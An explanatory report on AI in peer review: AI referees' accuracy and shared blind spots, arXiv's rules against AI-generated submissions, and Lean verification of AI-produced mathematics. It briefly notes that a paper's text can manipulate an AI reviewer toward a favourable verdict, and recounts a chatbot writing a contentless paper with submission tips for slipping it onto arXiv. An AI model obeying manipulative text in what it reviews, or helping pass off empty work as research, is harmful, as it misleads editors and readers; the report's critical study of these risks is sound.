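All three models were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more significant. On the combined measure, GPT-5.2 beat the best human (*p* = 0.009), the other two models roughly matched the best human, and all three beat the worst. The scientists rated the models less favorably when comparing whole reviews, judging GPT-5.2's at least as good as the best human's in 48.6% of comparisons and the other models' in about 30%.

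The limit of five criticisms probably helped the AI on the combined measure, though Kim and colleagues call the limit a stricter bar. A reviewer who may list only five points will leave out the trivial ones, while human referees, who averaged nearly nine, also listed typing errors and small requests. Counting good criticisms instead of percentages reverses the result. The best humans received 544 ratings that were good on all three measures and GPT-5.2 received 259, so an author would have got about twice as many valuable criticisms from the best human referee.

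The AI's lead also depends on significance, the hardest of the three to judge. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed 86% of the time on whether it was correct but only 60% of the time on how significant it was.

All 82 papers were later published, so the study tests how well AI helps to improve good papers, not whether it would have stopped a fraudulent or hopeless one.

### What AI reviewers notice and what they get wrong

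About 26% of the AI criticisms did not appear in any of the human reviews. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, almost the same share as for the AI criticisms that humans had also made, though fewer were highly significant. An AI reviewer therefore finds problems that a human panel misses. A single AI reviewer made 27% of the criticisms that a given human had made, and a second human made 26%, so an editor who replaces one of three referees with an AI loses little variety in the criticisms.

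Replacing all three human referees with AI would make the reviews less independent. In two AI reviews of the same paper, about 21% of the possible pairings of criticisms, one from each review, made the same point, compared with 3% in two human reviews. Together, the three models commented on 83% of the specific parts of the paper that humans had criticised but made only 46% of the same criticisms. The earlier estimate that three referees have a 64% chance of catching a given major error assumed that they work independently. That assumption is much less accurate for three AI reviewers, because an error that one misses is more likely to be missed by the others.

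The scientists also wrote comments on the AI reviews, including 260 about weaknesses. The most common weakness, raised in 54 comments, was misjudging what a field regards as normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce the analysis. The detail was missing, but the scientist explained that CERN, the laboratory behind the experiment, keeps it internal and does not expect authors to release it. The criticism was useless to the authors because they could not have acted on it, though an outsider might still agree with it.

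Another 46 comments were about excessive demands, and 37 were about reviews that said something was missing when it was in the paper. According to Claude Opus 4.5's review, a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected a known bias in climate models, but the correction and its equation were in lines 489 to 496. Kim and colleagues blame such errors on the way AI agents summarise earlier material when they have too many files to hold at once. Other complaints were about repetition among the three models (28 comments) and vague or long-winded reviews (24).

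Of the 132 comments on strengths, 45 praised the AI's attention to statistics and method, and 28 praised its reading of submitted code. In a paper on neural networks that model electrons in solids, GPT-5.2 found that the equation in the text did not match the published algorithm, and used the code to show why the difference mattered. A referee with two hours would seldom find this fault. The scientist who commented on the review was impressed, and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

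Between 14% and 18% of the AI's criticisms were wrong or unclear, and somebody has to spend time finding them. Scientists took 4.3 hours each, on average, to judge the reviews of one paper, about twice as long as a referee typically spends reviewing a paper. Editors would not need to be that thorough, but an editor who cannot tell a false criticism from a true one may make authors run pointless experiments.

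Newer models were not clearly better at this task. Kim and colleagues built an automatic version of their test, in which AI rates the criticisms instead of scientists, and measured what share of the human referees' best criticisms each model also made. GPT-5.2 made 32% of them and its successor GPT-5.4 made 27%, although nearly all of GPT-5.4's criticisms passed the rating. When GPT-5.4 could make 15 criticisms instead of five, its share rose to 42%. These scores date from early 2026 and shouldn't be treated as an upper limit, because more capable models have appeared since.

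### AI comments on the referees' own reports

ICLR tried a more cautious approach for its 2025 conference and left the reviewing to people. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes ICLR's system, which read each report about an hour after the referee submitted it and looked for vague criticism, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks. It sent its suggestions privately to the referee, who could ignore them. Each report took about a minute to process and cost around 50 cents.

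Eligibility for feedback was random, so differences between the groups are good evidence of the feedback's effects. Referees revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reports that received feedback, compared with 9.4% of reports in the group that was not eligible. In a typical revision, a referee replaced a complaint that a method had been tested on only one kind of task with a question about how it might be adapted to others. Two researchers compared old and new versions without knowing which was which, and preferred the new one in 89 of 100 cases. However, this sample came from referees who had adopted most of the suggestions.

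The feedback added an average of 14 words per eligible report, and authors' replies to the referees were 6% longer. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with at least one eligible report and 30.8% for papers with none, a difference that chance could explain. Referees' scores did not change noticeably. The system made some reports clearer, but there is no sign that it changed which papers were accepted.

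The system also rarely pointed out referees' misunderstandings. To avoid false accusations, it did so only when it was certain and could quote the passage the referee had overlooked, and nearly all its suggestions were requests for more detail. This caution was sensible given how often the AI reviewers in Kim and colleagues' study misread papers. The tool is cheap and probably does little harm, but it gives referees slightly more work and does not shorten the queue.

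### Reviews that AI wrote without saying so

While organisers ran these experiments, some referees were using AI on their own initiative. Thakkar and colleagues cite an estimate that 10.6% of reviewers at ICLR 2024 had used a language model to help draft their reviews. Pangram Labs, whose detector Richard She used on biomedical papers, estimated that AI had generated 21% of the reviews for ICLR 2026. The two estimates come from different methods, so they do not prove that the practice doubled. More than half of researchers now use AI for peer review, often against guidance, according to the headline of a 2026 *Nature* article that Biswas and colleagues cite.

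A detector analyzes wording, which reveals little about how carefully a referee read the paper. A referee who studied a manuscript for three hours and had a chatbot turn rough notes into English may get the same result as one who never opened the file. Someone who rewrites an AI review by hand may escape detection. False alarms also matter more when they lead to accusations. ICLR 2026 had roughly 72,000 reviews, so a detector that wrongly flagged one human review in 1,000 would implicate dozens of innocent referees.

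If the 21% is right, each paper has four reviews, and AI-generated reviews are distributed at random, then 61% of papers received at least one and about 20% received two or more. When two reviews generated by similar software raise the same objection, a paper's authors may think two experts raised it independently, and so may the area chair, who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Undeclared AI reviews also include a score, which AAAI deliberately left out of its AI reviews, and Kim and colleagues mention reports that careless use of AI inflates scores and makes feedback generic.

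Conferences can punish referees who break bans on AI more easily than journals can. In 2026 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) rejected papers submitted by reviewers who had broken its ban. This penalty works because conference referees are often authors too. A journal's referees usually have no paper under review there, and the journal's main sanction is to stop asking them to referee, which is unpaid work.

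Even if a venue bans secret use of AI, the text of a paper can manipulate an openly used AI reviewer into giving a more favourable verdict. People can be manipulated too, but different people fall for different things, whereas a weakness in one model affects every paper it reviews. Some respondents at AAAI worried that authors would gradually learn to write papers that score well with the AI instead of improving the science. A human who reads both the paper and the AI's report offers some protection, which a venue loses if it lets AI decide alone.

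### Whether AI can tell which work matters

Referees also have to decide whether a correct paper is worth publishing. AAAI's respondents thought AI was weak at this, and a test from AI safety research supports them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers had preferred, using 92 pairs. Guessing would score 50%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%, against an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Nearly all the models scored so close to 50% that they might have been guessing.

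Fable 5's score may also be due to chance, which alone moves a score on 92 pairs by about ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on general tests of AI agents but scored near 50% here, so their general ability doesn't seem to have carried over to this task.

The human score of 77% also overstates human performance. The researchers' estimated agreement was only 53% before they discussed the proposals with one another. It rose to 68% after discussion, when Baig and colleagues kept only the preferences held with strong confidence, and to 77% when they also required a clear gap in scores. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that the judges had the resources to form a considered opinion. The NeurIPS experiments showed that conference referees do little better.

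A model's performance also depends on the task. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, and Baig and colleagues found some evidence that models give too much weight to how closely a proposal answers its assigned question. AI wrote all the TASTE proposals, which concerned AI safety, so a model might do better or worse at judging finished chemistry papers.

For now, an editor has more reason to trust AI when it says a statistical test is invalid than when it says a paper is unimportant. A mistaken judgement of importance is also harder to correct, because an author can point to an equation that a reviewer said was missing but has no similar way to prove that the work is interesting.

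### More verdicts or more checking

Many developers train or evaluate AI reviewers by how well they reproduce human scores. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) argues that this is the wrong goal, even when the scores come from an excellent conference. A score summarises what a few busy people thought after limited checking. Software that predicts scores can produce any number of verdicts without anyone checking more than before.

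Their model makes the argument precise. Papers contain claims, and a venue has the capacity to check only some of them. Verification pressure, written *Λ*, compares the two:

*Λ* = (claims received × cost of decisive evidence per claim) / (capacity to produce such evidence).

If *Λ* is 1 or less, referees can check everything. Above 1, they check a share *q* = 1/*Λ* and otherwise rely on cheap signs of quality, such as a small improvement on a benchmark or impressive-looking mathematics. Let *r* be the variance of the errors in those signs divided by the variance in the papers' true quality. The correlation between scores and true quality is then

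*ρ* = 1 / √(1 + (1 − *q*)² · *r*).

If a venue receives twice as many claims as it can check and *r* = 1, half the claims get checked and the correlation is 0.89. If AI-assisted authors double the number of claims, the share checked, *q*, falls to a quarter and the correlation to 0.80. An AI that imitates referees' scores would clear the queue but leave the correlation at 0.80, while one that doubled the amount of checking would bring it back to 0.89.

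The formula treats every score as a blend of checking and guesswork. In their verbal description, however, You and colleagues have referees check some papers fully and others not at all. A formula for that process has no square and gives lower correlations, 0.82 and 0.76, but the argument still holds. The assumption that checking always reveals the truth is more doubtful, and the *BMJ*'s referees are evidence against it.

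In the model, authors divide their effort between work that would survive a check and work that merely looks good. Looking good pays off only when nobody checks, so its return is (1 − *q*)·*γ*, where *γ* measures how effective such polishing is. AI raises *γ*. Once that return exceeds the return on even the first hour of honest effort, a purely self-interested author stops trying to be right. A conference could reach this point while its reputation is still high, because that reputation reflects papers it checked in the past.

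You et al. call this collapse inevitable if claims and AI polish keep growing exponentially while checking capacity stays fixed. That is a strong conclusion, given that nobody has yet measured the model's quantities at a real venue. Many authors also care about being right for its own sake, or fear a public correction. The argument is still sound as a warning about score prediction, and the NeurIPS experiments strengthen it, because an AI that perfectly imitated one referee would also reproduce opinions that other referees did not share.

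Supporters of AI reviewing can reply that the better systems already run checks. AAAI's system could run code and look up earlier papers, and the models in Kim and colleagues' study compared manuscripts with their authors' programs. You and colleagues propose that AI do this kind of checking as a hostile auditor, leaving evidence that a person can inspect, such as the output of a test, instead of an opinion.

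It is less certain how much the tools contribute. At AAAI, the correctness stage could run code. On its own, it caught 69% of planted correctness errors, compared with 61% for the single request, but chance could explain that gain. The experiments stage, which could also run code, improved clearly, from 52% to 67%. Both stages also had more detailed instructions than the single request, so the test does not isolate the benefit of running code.

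Code and cited papers are relatively easy to check because the evidence comes with the manuscript or is on the web. A formally verified proof is even easier to check. An AI auditor can rerun an analysis in minutes but, like a human referee, cannot tell from the manuscript whether the experiment took place.

These limits suggest that AI can remove the delay in checking a manuscript for errors. A journal could run the checks on the day a manuscript arrives and send the author the results, with the evidence, before it looks for referees. Authors could then correct a mismatched equation or contest a false alarm before anyone else spends time on the paper. A one-day verdict would be riskier because it would remove most of the deterrent that Azar describes, and any errors in the verdicts would attract still more weak papers through Bergstrom and Gross's feedback loop.

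## How preprint servers filter papers before refereeing

Moderators at arXiv quickly check papers soon after they arrive, but they decide only whether a paper belongs on the server, not whether it is right. In September 2026 arXiv received twice as many submissions as two years earlier, and in the year up to October 2026 it introduced or tightened four rules to keep the check manageable.

### From submission to posting

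Before submitting to arXiv, an author who is new to a subject area needs an endorsement, usually from an established arXiv author. arXiv asks endorsers to check that the paper suits the subject and that its author knows the basics of the field. It does not ask them to read the paper in detail or verify that it is correct.

The author then picks a category, such as cs.AI for artificial intelligence, and submits the paper. Software helps screen it, and a volunteer moderator with a doctorate or similar degree in the field looks at it. In CERN Courier's *At the bend in the curve* (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explains that moderators mostly glance at the title and abstract, and often know the people involved. New authors get a closer look, while an established author's next paper usually passes unless something raises a concern.

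Moderators hold a smaller share of papers because they are in the wrong category, outside arXiv's scope, nonsensical, or odd enough to need checking. Moderators can then post the paper, move it to another category or decline it, but they don't give the author feedback. Authors can appeal to the senior academics who chair each section, but the chairs mainly check whether the moderator followed procedure and seldom overrule decisions about content.

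Nobody in this process works through the proofs, reruns the analysis or systematically looks up the references. Sigurðsson gives a reason not to demand correctness at this stage, at least in theoretical physics, where many breakthrough papers had flaws that others later fixed. For most of arXiv's history, authors also had reason to be careful, because colleagues would read their papers and remember the mistakes.

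### Why skimming no longer works

Paul Ginsparg, the physicist who founded arXiv in 1991, calls a moderator's quick look at a submission the "one look approximation to peer review." Singh (2025), who interviewed Ginsparg for the research institute Data & Society, explains that this used to work because a paper claiming Einstein was wrong typically showed no knowledge of why physicists think he was right. A moderator could therefore reject it without checking the equations.

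AI can now supply vocabulary, citations and structure that a paper would otherwise lack. Ginsparg says that the abstract and even individual paragraphs may look reasonable, and that the problem appears only when a reader tries to follow the logic. Moderators used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. If skimming an abstract takes two minutes and following the argument takes thirty, fifteen papers take a full day instead of half an hour.

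Ginsparg's son asked a chatbot how to publicise a new theory of the universe. In under five minutes, it produced a complete paper with figures and references but no technical content. It also gave instructions for submitting the paper to arXiv, including a tip to register from an institutional email address.

Monthly submissions to arXiv also grew. They doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then nearly doubled again in two, to 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, a post on arXiv's blog (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, or about 22 for every 100 papers. Most of the growth after 2024 came in the final year, since Singh puts the September 2025 total at 26,000. Submissions to cs.AI rose more than sixfold in two years, while other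 categories roughly doubled.

Rejection rates have climbed since 2023. CERN Courier (2026) reports in *arXiv's one-strike rule on AI* that the number of papers on hold has climbed faster, and these papers take up the most staff and moderator time.

Fabricated references give a rough measure of what gets past moderators. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared papers on arXiv with 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected. By August 2025, an estimated 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were to papers that do not exist, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Moderators presumably rejected these manuscripts for other faults. An estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references still got through. If that estimate and the 4.5-fold difference describe the same period, rejecting as many papers at random would have let through about 94%, so moderation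 does better than chance.

Other servers have the same problem to different degrees. In August 2025, Zhao and colleagues estimated that fabricated references made up 0.39% of all references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv and 1.91% on SSRN; they did not examine medRxiv. These rates can't be used to rank the servers' moderation, because the servers cover different fields and the researchers extracted references from each differently. SocArXiv, a smaller server for the social sciences, has no software to send papers to moderators in the right field, so all its volunteers look at every submission. It now requires submitting authors to have an ORCID, a researcher identifier that anyone can register for free.

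### Surveys and first-time authors

On 31 October 2025, arXiv's computer science section stopped posting position papers, which argue for a view, and surveys of earlier research unless a journal or conference had already refereed and accepted them. arXiv complained that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies," 404 Media reported. Surveys are among the easiest papers to generate because they need no experiment or proof. Authors must supply evidence of acceptance, and moderators will probably reject papers without it.

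arXiv published no figures to support the rule, so Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, produced some. They used a language model to sort computer science papers by type and two detectors to estimate how many AI had written, working mainly from titles and abstracts:

| Detector | Surveys and position papers, 2023 | Surveys and position papers, 2025 | Other papers, 2023 | Other papers, 2025 |
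|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha (counts telltale adjectives) | 12.9% | 28.2% | 6.2% | 18.9% |
| Pangram | 7.4% | 43.3% | 2.7% | 23.3% |

Both detectors support arXiv's belief that AI text is more common in surveys and position papers. But computer scientists post far more papers of other kinds, so even if the rule kept out every AI-written survey and position paper, about 85% of the AI-written papers would remain. The rule also affects some subjects much more than others, since surveys and position papers made up 49% of papers in Computers and Society but only 2% in computer vision. People wrote most of these surveys and position papers.

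An author could get around the rule by adding a small experiment to a survey and presenting it as original research, or by first getting the survey accepted at an undemanding journal.

The next rule dealt with newcomers, whom Ginsparg had identified as the main source of the surge. Until January 2026, first-time authors with an email address from a university or research institute could usually submit without an endorsement. Jones (2026) reports that since 21 January they have needed one from an established author in their field. The astronomer Ralph Wijers described the change as a response to fraudulent submissions, according to the same report. In mathematics, authors with an institutional address can still submit without an endorsement if they have also claimed a paper that a co-author submitted, according to arXiv's instruction page *Math Endorsement*.

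This rule is only as strict as the endorsers. One of them, Monperrus, asks for the full draft, skims it and then runs an automated AI review, because reading every paper in depth takes too long. Others may check less. A newcomer can comply without changing the paper, by finding a lenient endorser or a co-author who can already submit. The rule is hardest on newcomers who have a sound paper but know nobody in the field.

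### A year's ban for unchecked AI output

In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chaired arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what AI had written. According to 404 Media, his examples include fabricated references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as a note to fill in a table with the real numbers. He argued that if authors missed such errors, nobody can trust anything else in the paper.

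arXiv uses a detection program to find suspect papers, and readers can report any that it misses. According to Particle News, a moderator must document the evidence and a section chair must confirm it before a ban takes effect, and authors can appeal. arXiv normally holds all co-authors responsible. For a collaboration of thousands, it leaves the group to find and punish the member who posted the paper, whom arXiv may also suspend.

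Research-integrity specialists disagree about how much the ban will achieve. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026), Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin supports it as a measure aimed mainly at paper mills. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University points out that thousands of arXiv papers a year contain fabricated references, and that staff would have to judge each case and answer the appeals. If staff pursue only a few cases, authors will have little reason to worry.

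Paper mills may also be best able to avoid the ban. They could use one program to look up references and another to search for stock chatbot phrases, then remove the incontrovertible evidence while leaving invented data or a faulty argument untouched. The ban would then mostly catch careless individuals. Sigurðsson says that arXiv has possible countermeasures, but each takes a lot of work to test and install and soon stops being useful as AI improves and authors adapt.

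### Two submissions a month

Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has limited each person to two new submissions per calendar month, in any field. A limit of three active submissions at a time still applies, and dates from 2024 according to 闻乐 (2026), a reporter for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Boboris explains that before AI, there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could write papers, and moderators restricted the few people who went well above it. The cap is a "stopgap" while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. Gault (2026), writing for 404 Media, reports that arXiv is worried about thin papers, studies split into several papers, and dense AI-written text.

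The cap is far easier to enforce than the ban because arXiv only has to count papers. Rejected papers count toward it, since they also take moderators' time, but papers that authors withdraw before posting do not. Revisions of posted papers have a separate, looser limit.

Each paper counts only against the allowance of the person who submits it, so co-authors can take turns. The astronomer who blogs as telescoper (2026) supports the reason for the cap but expects large collaborations to get round it this way. A paper mill could do the same, since ten people who add their names to one another's papers can submit 20 a month without improving any of them.

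In October, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, or about 1% more per day, though the extra day was a Saturday. The cap did not bring the total down, but it may have slowed the growth. Submissions had been rising by nearly 4% a month over the previous year, and nobody knows how many would have arrived without the cap.

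The total number of submissions is a poor test of the cap because arXiv has not limited how many people may submit. If 21,076 people submitted two papers each, the total would be 42,152. arXiv's complaint was about a few very prolific authors. Judging the cap would require knowing how many papers those authors submitted before and after it, how many papers moderators put on hold, and how long sound papers waited.

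### Fair shares or a limit on science

Dietterich defends the cap as a matter of fairness. In a statement that Gault quotes, he says that a relatively small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up too much of the moderators' time, so good papers "can be delayed for days or weeks." A few weeks is short by journal standards, but speed is the main thing a preprint server offers.

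Avasthi (2026), who has long argued for open science, objects that the cap ties the amount of research arXiv can share to the time its volunteers have. A researcher who uses AI and automated experiments may now answer a question in days, and the cap first affects people who work that fast. Avasthi also thinks the cap will hurt a laboratory that finishes three papers at once, a student posting thesis chapters and anyone with a conference deadline.

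The cap is a small inconvenience for most of these people. The laboratory can have a different co-author submit the third paper, and a student working alone can post the third chapter the following month. The cap is a bigger problem for someone who keeps producing sound papers faster than it allows. A researcher who finishes three a month alone would have 12 waiting after a year, enough to use up the next six months' allowance. Few people work at that pace today, but more will as AI improves, and the cap restricts them as much as it restricts people who generate junk.

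Avasthi also argues that if a few authors cause the strain, arXiv should restrict those authors. It already reserves the right to do so. But moderators have to read papers to find out who is submitting bad ones, and arXiv is short of moderators' time. A general cap saves that time but also restricts people who did nothing wrong, and Avasthi notes that arXiv has not said what would lead it to lift the cap.

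Avasthi would rather have software check papers and give faster treatment to those that come with their data, code and a record of how AI contributed. This would help with papers that have no real research behind them, though arXiv would have to keep replacing the software as authors learned to satisfy it. It would help less with papers that are correct but of no interest to anyone, which Sigurðsson expects AI to produce in large numbers. Software could confirm that these papers are correct, but someone would still have to decide whether arXiv should post them all.

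### Sending papers back to the journals

Under several of its rules, arXiv waits for a journal or conference to judge doubtful papers. Surveys and position papers in computer science must be accepted by one first. Dietterich says the same is true of papers by authors returning from a ban, although Sigurðsson says this applies only in some cases and typically ends after three accepted papers. arXiv may also require a journal's acceptance before it considers an appeal against rejection.

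Requiring peer review before posting saves moderators work but gives more to referees, who are already in short supply. It also brings back the delay that preprints had removed for surveys of language models and position papers on current debates, which go out of date quickly.

Journals do not reliably remove the faults that concern arXiv, which makes the delay harder to justify. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing references they could not match to any real paper, and found that 85.3% of those references remained in the journal version.

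## Checking AI-generated mathematics

An expert can check a mathematical proof from the manuscript alone, without laboratory records or new data. Software such as Lean can even check proofs by computer. If fast checking can replace slow review in any field, it should be able to do so in mathematics. AI companies tested this in the autumn of 2026 by releasing far more proofs than mathematicians could read.

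### 722 manuscripts in one evening

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased internal model on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The company had tried the model on about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups of results, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). That is a success rate of about 9% if each group deals with one problem. The claims included a solution to the four-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which concerns the size of sets that contain a line segment in every direction. One AI agent produced nearly all the results from a single prompt, according to a Scientific American report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

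In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman cites OpenAI's figure that the model worked for an average of three hours per result. Friedman also notes that every paper lists only "OpenAI" as its author, so readers have no named person to question. If one expert could check a manuscript a week, checking the whole release would take about 14 working years.

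*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged in its release notes that the results were at different stages of verification and that roughly 42% of the main ones had Lean proofs. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen others by 8 October.

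None of the three withdrawn papers came with Lean code. But the code OpenAI supplied covers less than one might assume from the 42% figure. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, a prominent advocate of Lean, counts 290 theorems with code and says that for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its headline Lean theorem is only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. It described the files as code that accompanies the papers, which a hurried reader could easily mistake for that claim.

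About a week before the release, an advisory group that OpenAI had helped to assemble published guidelines based on comments from hundreds of researchers. The group asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models, because outsiders cannot examine the systems behind the proofs. OpenAI said it had followed the group's advice on how to publish, but it rejected this request, saying it needs such tests to develop better research tools. It released summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

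*The Industrialization of Noise*, an essay from November 2026, argues that whoever produces a result must demonstrate its importance, and that a company whose AI has solved an important problem should let mathematicians scrutinize its case for the result's importance instead of posting 722 manuscripts. This would return the work of sorting to the producer, who knows most about which results are worth reading. It would also leave the other results unposted, and journals could not easily take them instead. Craven (2026), a professor at Birmingham, argues in *Where will all the papers go?* that the journal system cannot absorb a 50% increase in submissions, and reports that monthly mathematics papers on arXiv rose from 4,040 in January 2026 to 6,307 in August. He could now produce two papers a day on minor questions and still read them carefully. He also asks why AI's output should go to journals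 at all, since a company does not need the certification that a young mathematician needs to get a job.

### What later checks of the papers found

OpenAI reviewed its papers internally but missed many mistakes. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI checker called OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints on central problems, including the Kakeya paper. Experts confirmed the mistakes. The main conclusions survived after the proofs were revised, but a reader trying to follow the original proofs would have got stuck.

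A clean report from an ordinary AI reviewer is therefore weak evidence by itself that a proof is correct. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* describes a manuscript about two ways of constructing a basis, in which GPT-6 Pro drafted the proof and another OpenAI system, Codex, reviewed it. OSVerify then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired it and three more AI reviews found no errors, but OSVerify found a second error that broke the proof again. Similar AI reviewers tend to miss the same errors, as they do in other fields.

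### Why some checks take minutes and others months

The time needed to check a proof depends much more on its form than on the difficulty of the problem. The Jacobian conjecture had been open for decades, yet its counterexample is easy to check. The conjecture concerns maps made of polynomials, which send each point in *n*-dimensional space to another point. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much it stretches volume near each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, a second polynomial map can undo the first.

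By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. To confirm such a counterexample, a mathematician calculates the map's Jacobian determinant, which is routine algebra, and shows that the map sends two different points to the same place, so the map has no inverse. Months of refereeing would add nothing to this check. Terence Tao, a winner of the Fields Medal, wrote in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the counterexample was extremely quick to verify, though brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

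OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) that correctness in research-level mathematics is hard to establish without expert review. That May, an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that among *n* points in a plane, the number of pairs exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than *n*. Nine outside mathematicians verified the written argument, The Decoder reported.

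Nine experts is three or four times as many as a journal normally finds. The problem was famous enough to attract people who already cared about it. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who praised the result, had once tried to disprove the conjecture, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Having nine experts review each of October's 372 groups would take more than 3,300 reviews.

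A result does not have to be simple or famous to get a thorough check with Lean. On 24 November 2026 OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts reported that the proof passed Lean. People still had to check that it proved the right statement.

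### How Lean checks a proof

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, an author writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as computer code. A core program called the kernel then tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by a permitted rule. If any step fails, the whole proof fails, regardless of the quality of the prose or the author's reputation.

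Writing that code used to take people a long time. In November 2019 Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, wrote down a proof so complicated that he feared he had missed something. A year later he asked Buzzard whether Lean could check it, and Quanta Magazine (2021) reported about eight months later that Lean had confirmed it. AI can now do most of the translation. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers.

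Some authors already wait for verification to finish before announcing results. In September 2026, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster announced three results on fluid equations that Lean had verified but held back a fourth because its verification had not finished. Defenders of slow review value this kind of self-screening, which here relies on a test the author expects to be accurate.

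Buzzard lists four questions to answer before relying on AI-generated Lean code:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile, meaning that it runs through Lean without errors?
3. Does it prove that statement, and not some altered version?
4. Does the proof exploit a bug in Lean?

Buzzard illustrates the first question with Fermat's Last Theorem, according to which *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* has no solutions in positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. A two-line Lean version looks right but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. This error would do little damage, because a false statement has no valid proof. An error that makes the theorem easier to prove is more dangerous, because Lean will correctly accept a proof that doesn't establish the intended theorem.

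Answering the second question can require expensive hardware. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to lend him a machine with 96 processor cores. The fourth question is also a real concern. In August 2026, Lean's developers dealt with a bug that could have let a false proof through. The usual remedy is to run the same proof through several checkers written independently by different people, since one bug is unlikely to affect them all.

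As of mid-November mathematicians had not run all four tests on many of the October papers. Buzzard saw no reason to expect failures.

### One day for the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the well-understood ones at −2, −4, −6 and so on, has a real part of 1/2. The zeros govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line Lean proof of the hypothesis, produced with the company's model Claude.

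The Chinese science news site 科学网 reports in *AI攻克黎曼猜想”获Lean数学社区认证* (2026) that Alpöge published only a four-page note with the code because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten pages an hour, a referee would need more than 12 working years to read them.

The computer checks took hours. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, kept a public log at MIT with these times for 20 November:

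| Time (UTC) | Completed check |
|---|---|
| 16:43 | All 175,187 files compiled without errors |
| About 18:17 | Lean's kernel had rechecked every file |
| 19:06 | nanoda, an independent checker, accepted the whole proof after 28 minutes |
| 21:19 | con-leche, another independent checker, accepted it in just over three minutes and confirmed that it proved the intended statements |
| About 21:55 | lean4lean, a third independent checker, had accepted every file |

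To test the statement, the checkers compared what Alpöge's code had proved with a separate file that contained only the theorems to be proved and relied only on Mathlib, Lean's library of existing mathematics. Older versions of two checkers could not process one construction in the proof, and Sutherland recorded these results as no verdict rather than as rejections.

The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the statement and the proof were correct. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and got the same result. There are also formal proofs, relative to set theory, that two of the checkers cannot accept a false proof, which addresses most of the concern about bugs.

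This one-day check relied on slower, earlier work by others. Mathlib already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts in Lean and in number theory had examined carefully. The definition takes two lines because Mathlib also supplies the zeta function and everything else the definition depends on. A draft formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem, needs over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. If an AI system proved that statement tomorrow, mathematicians would have to spend much of their time checking its definitions.

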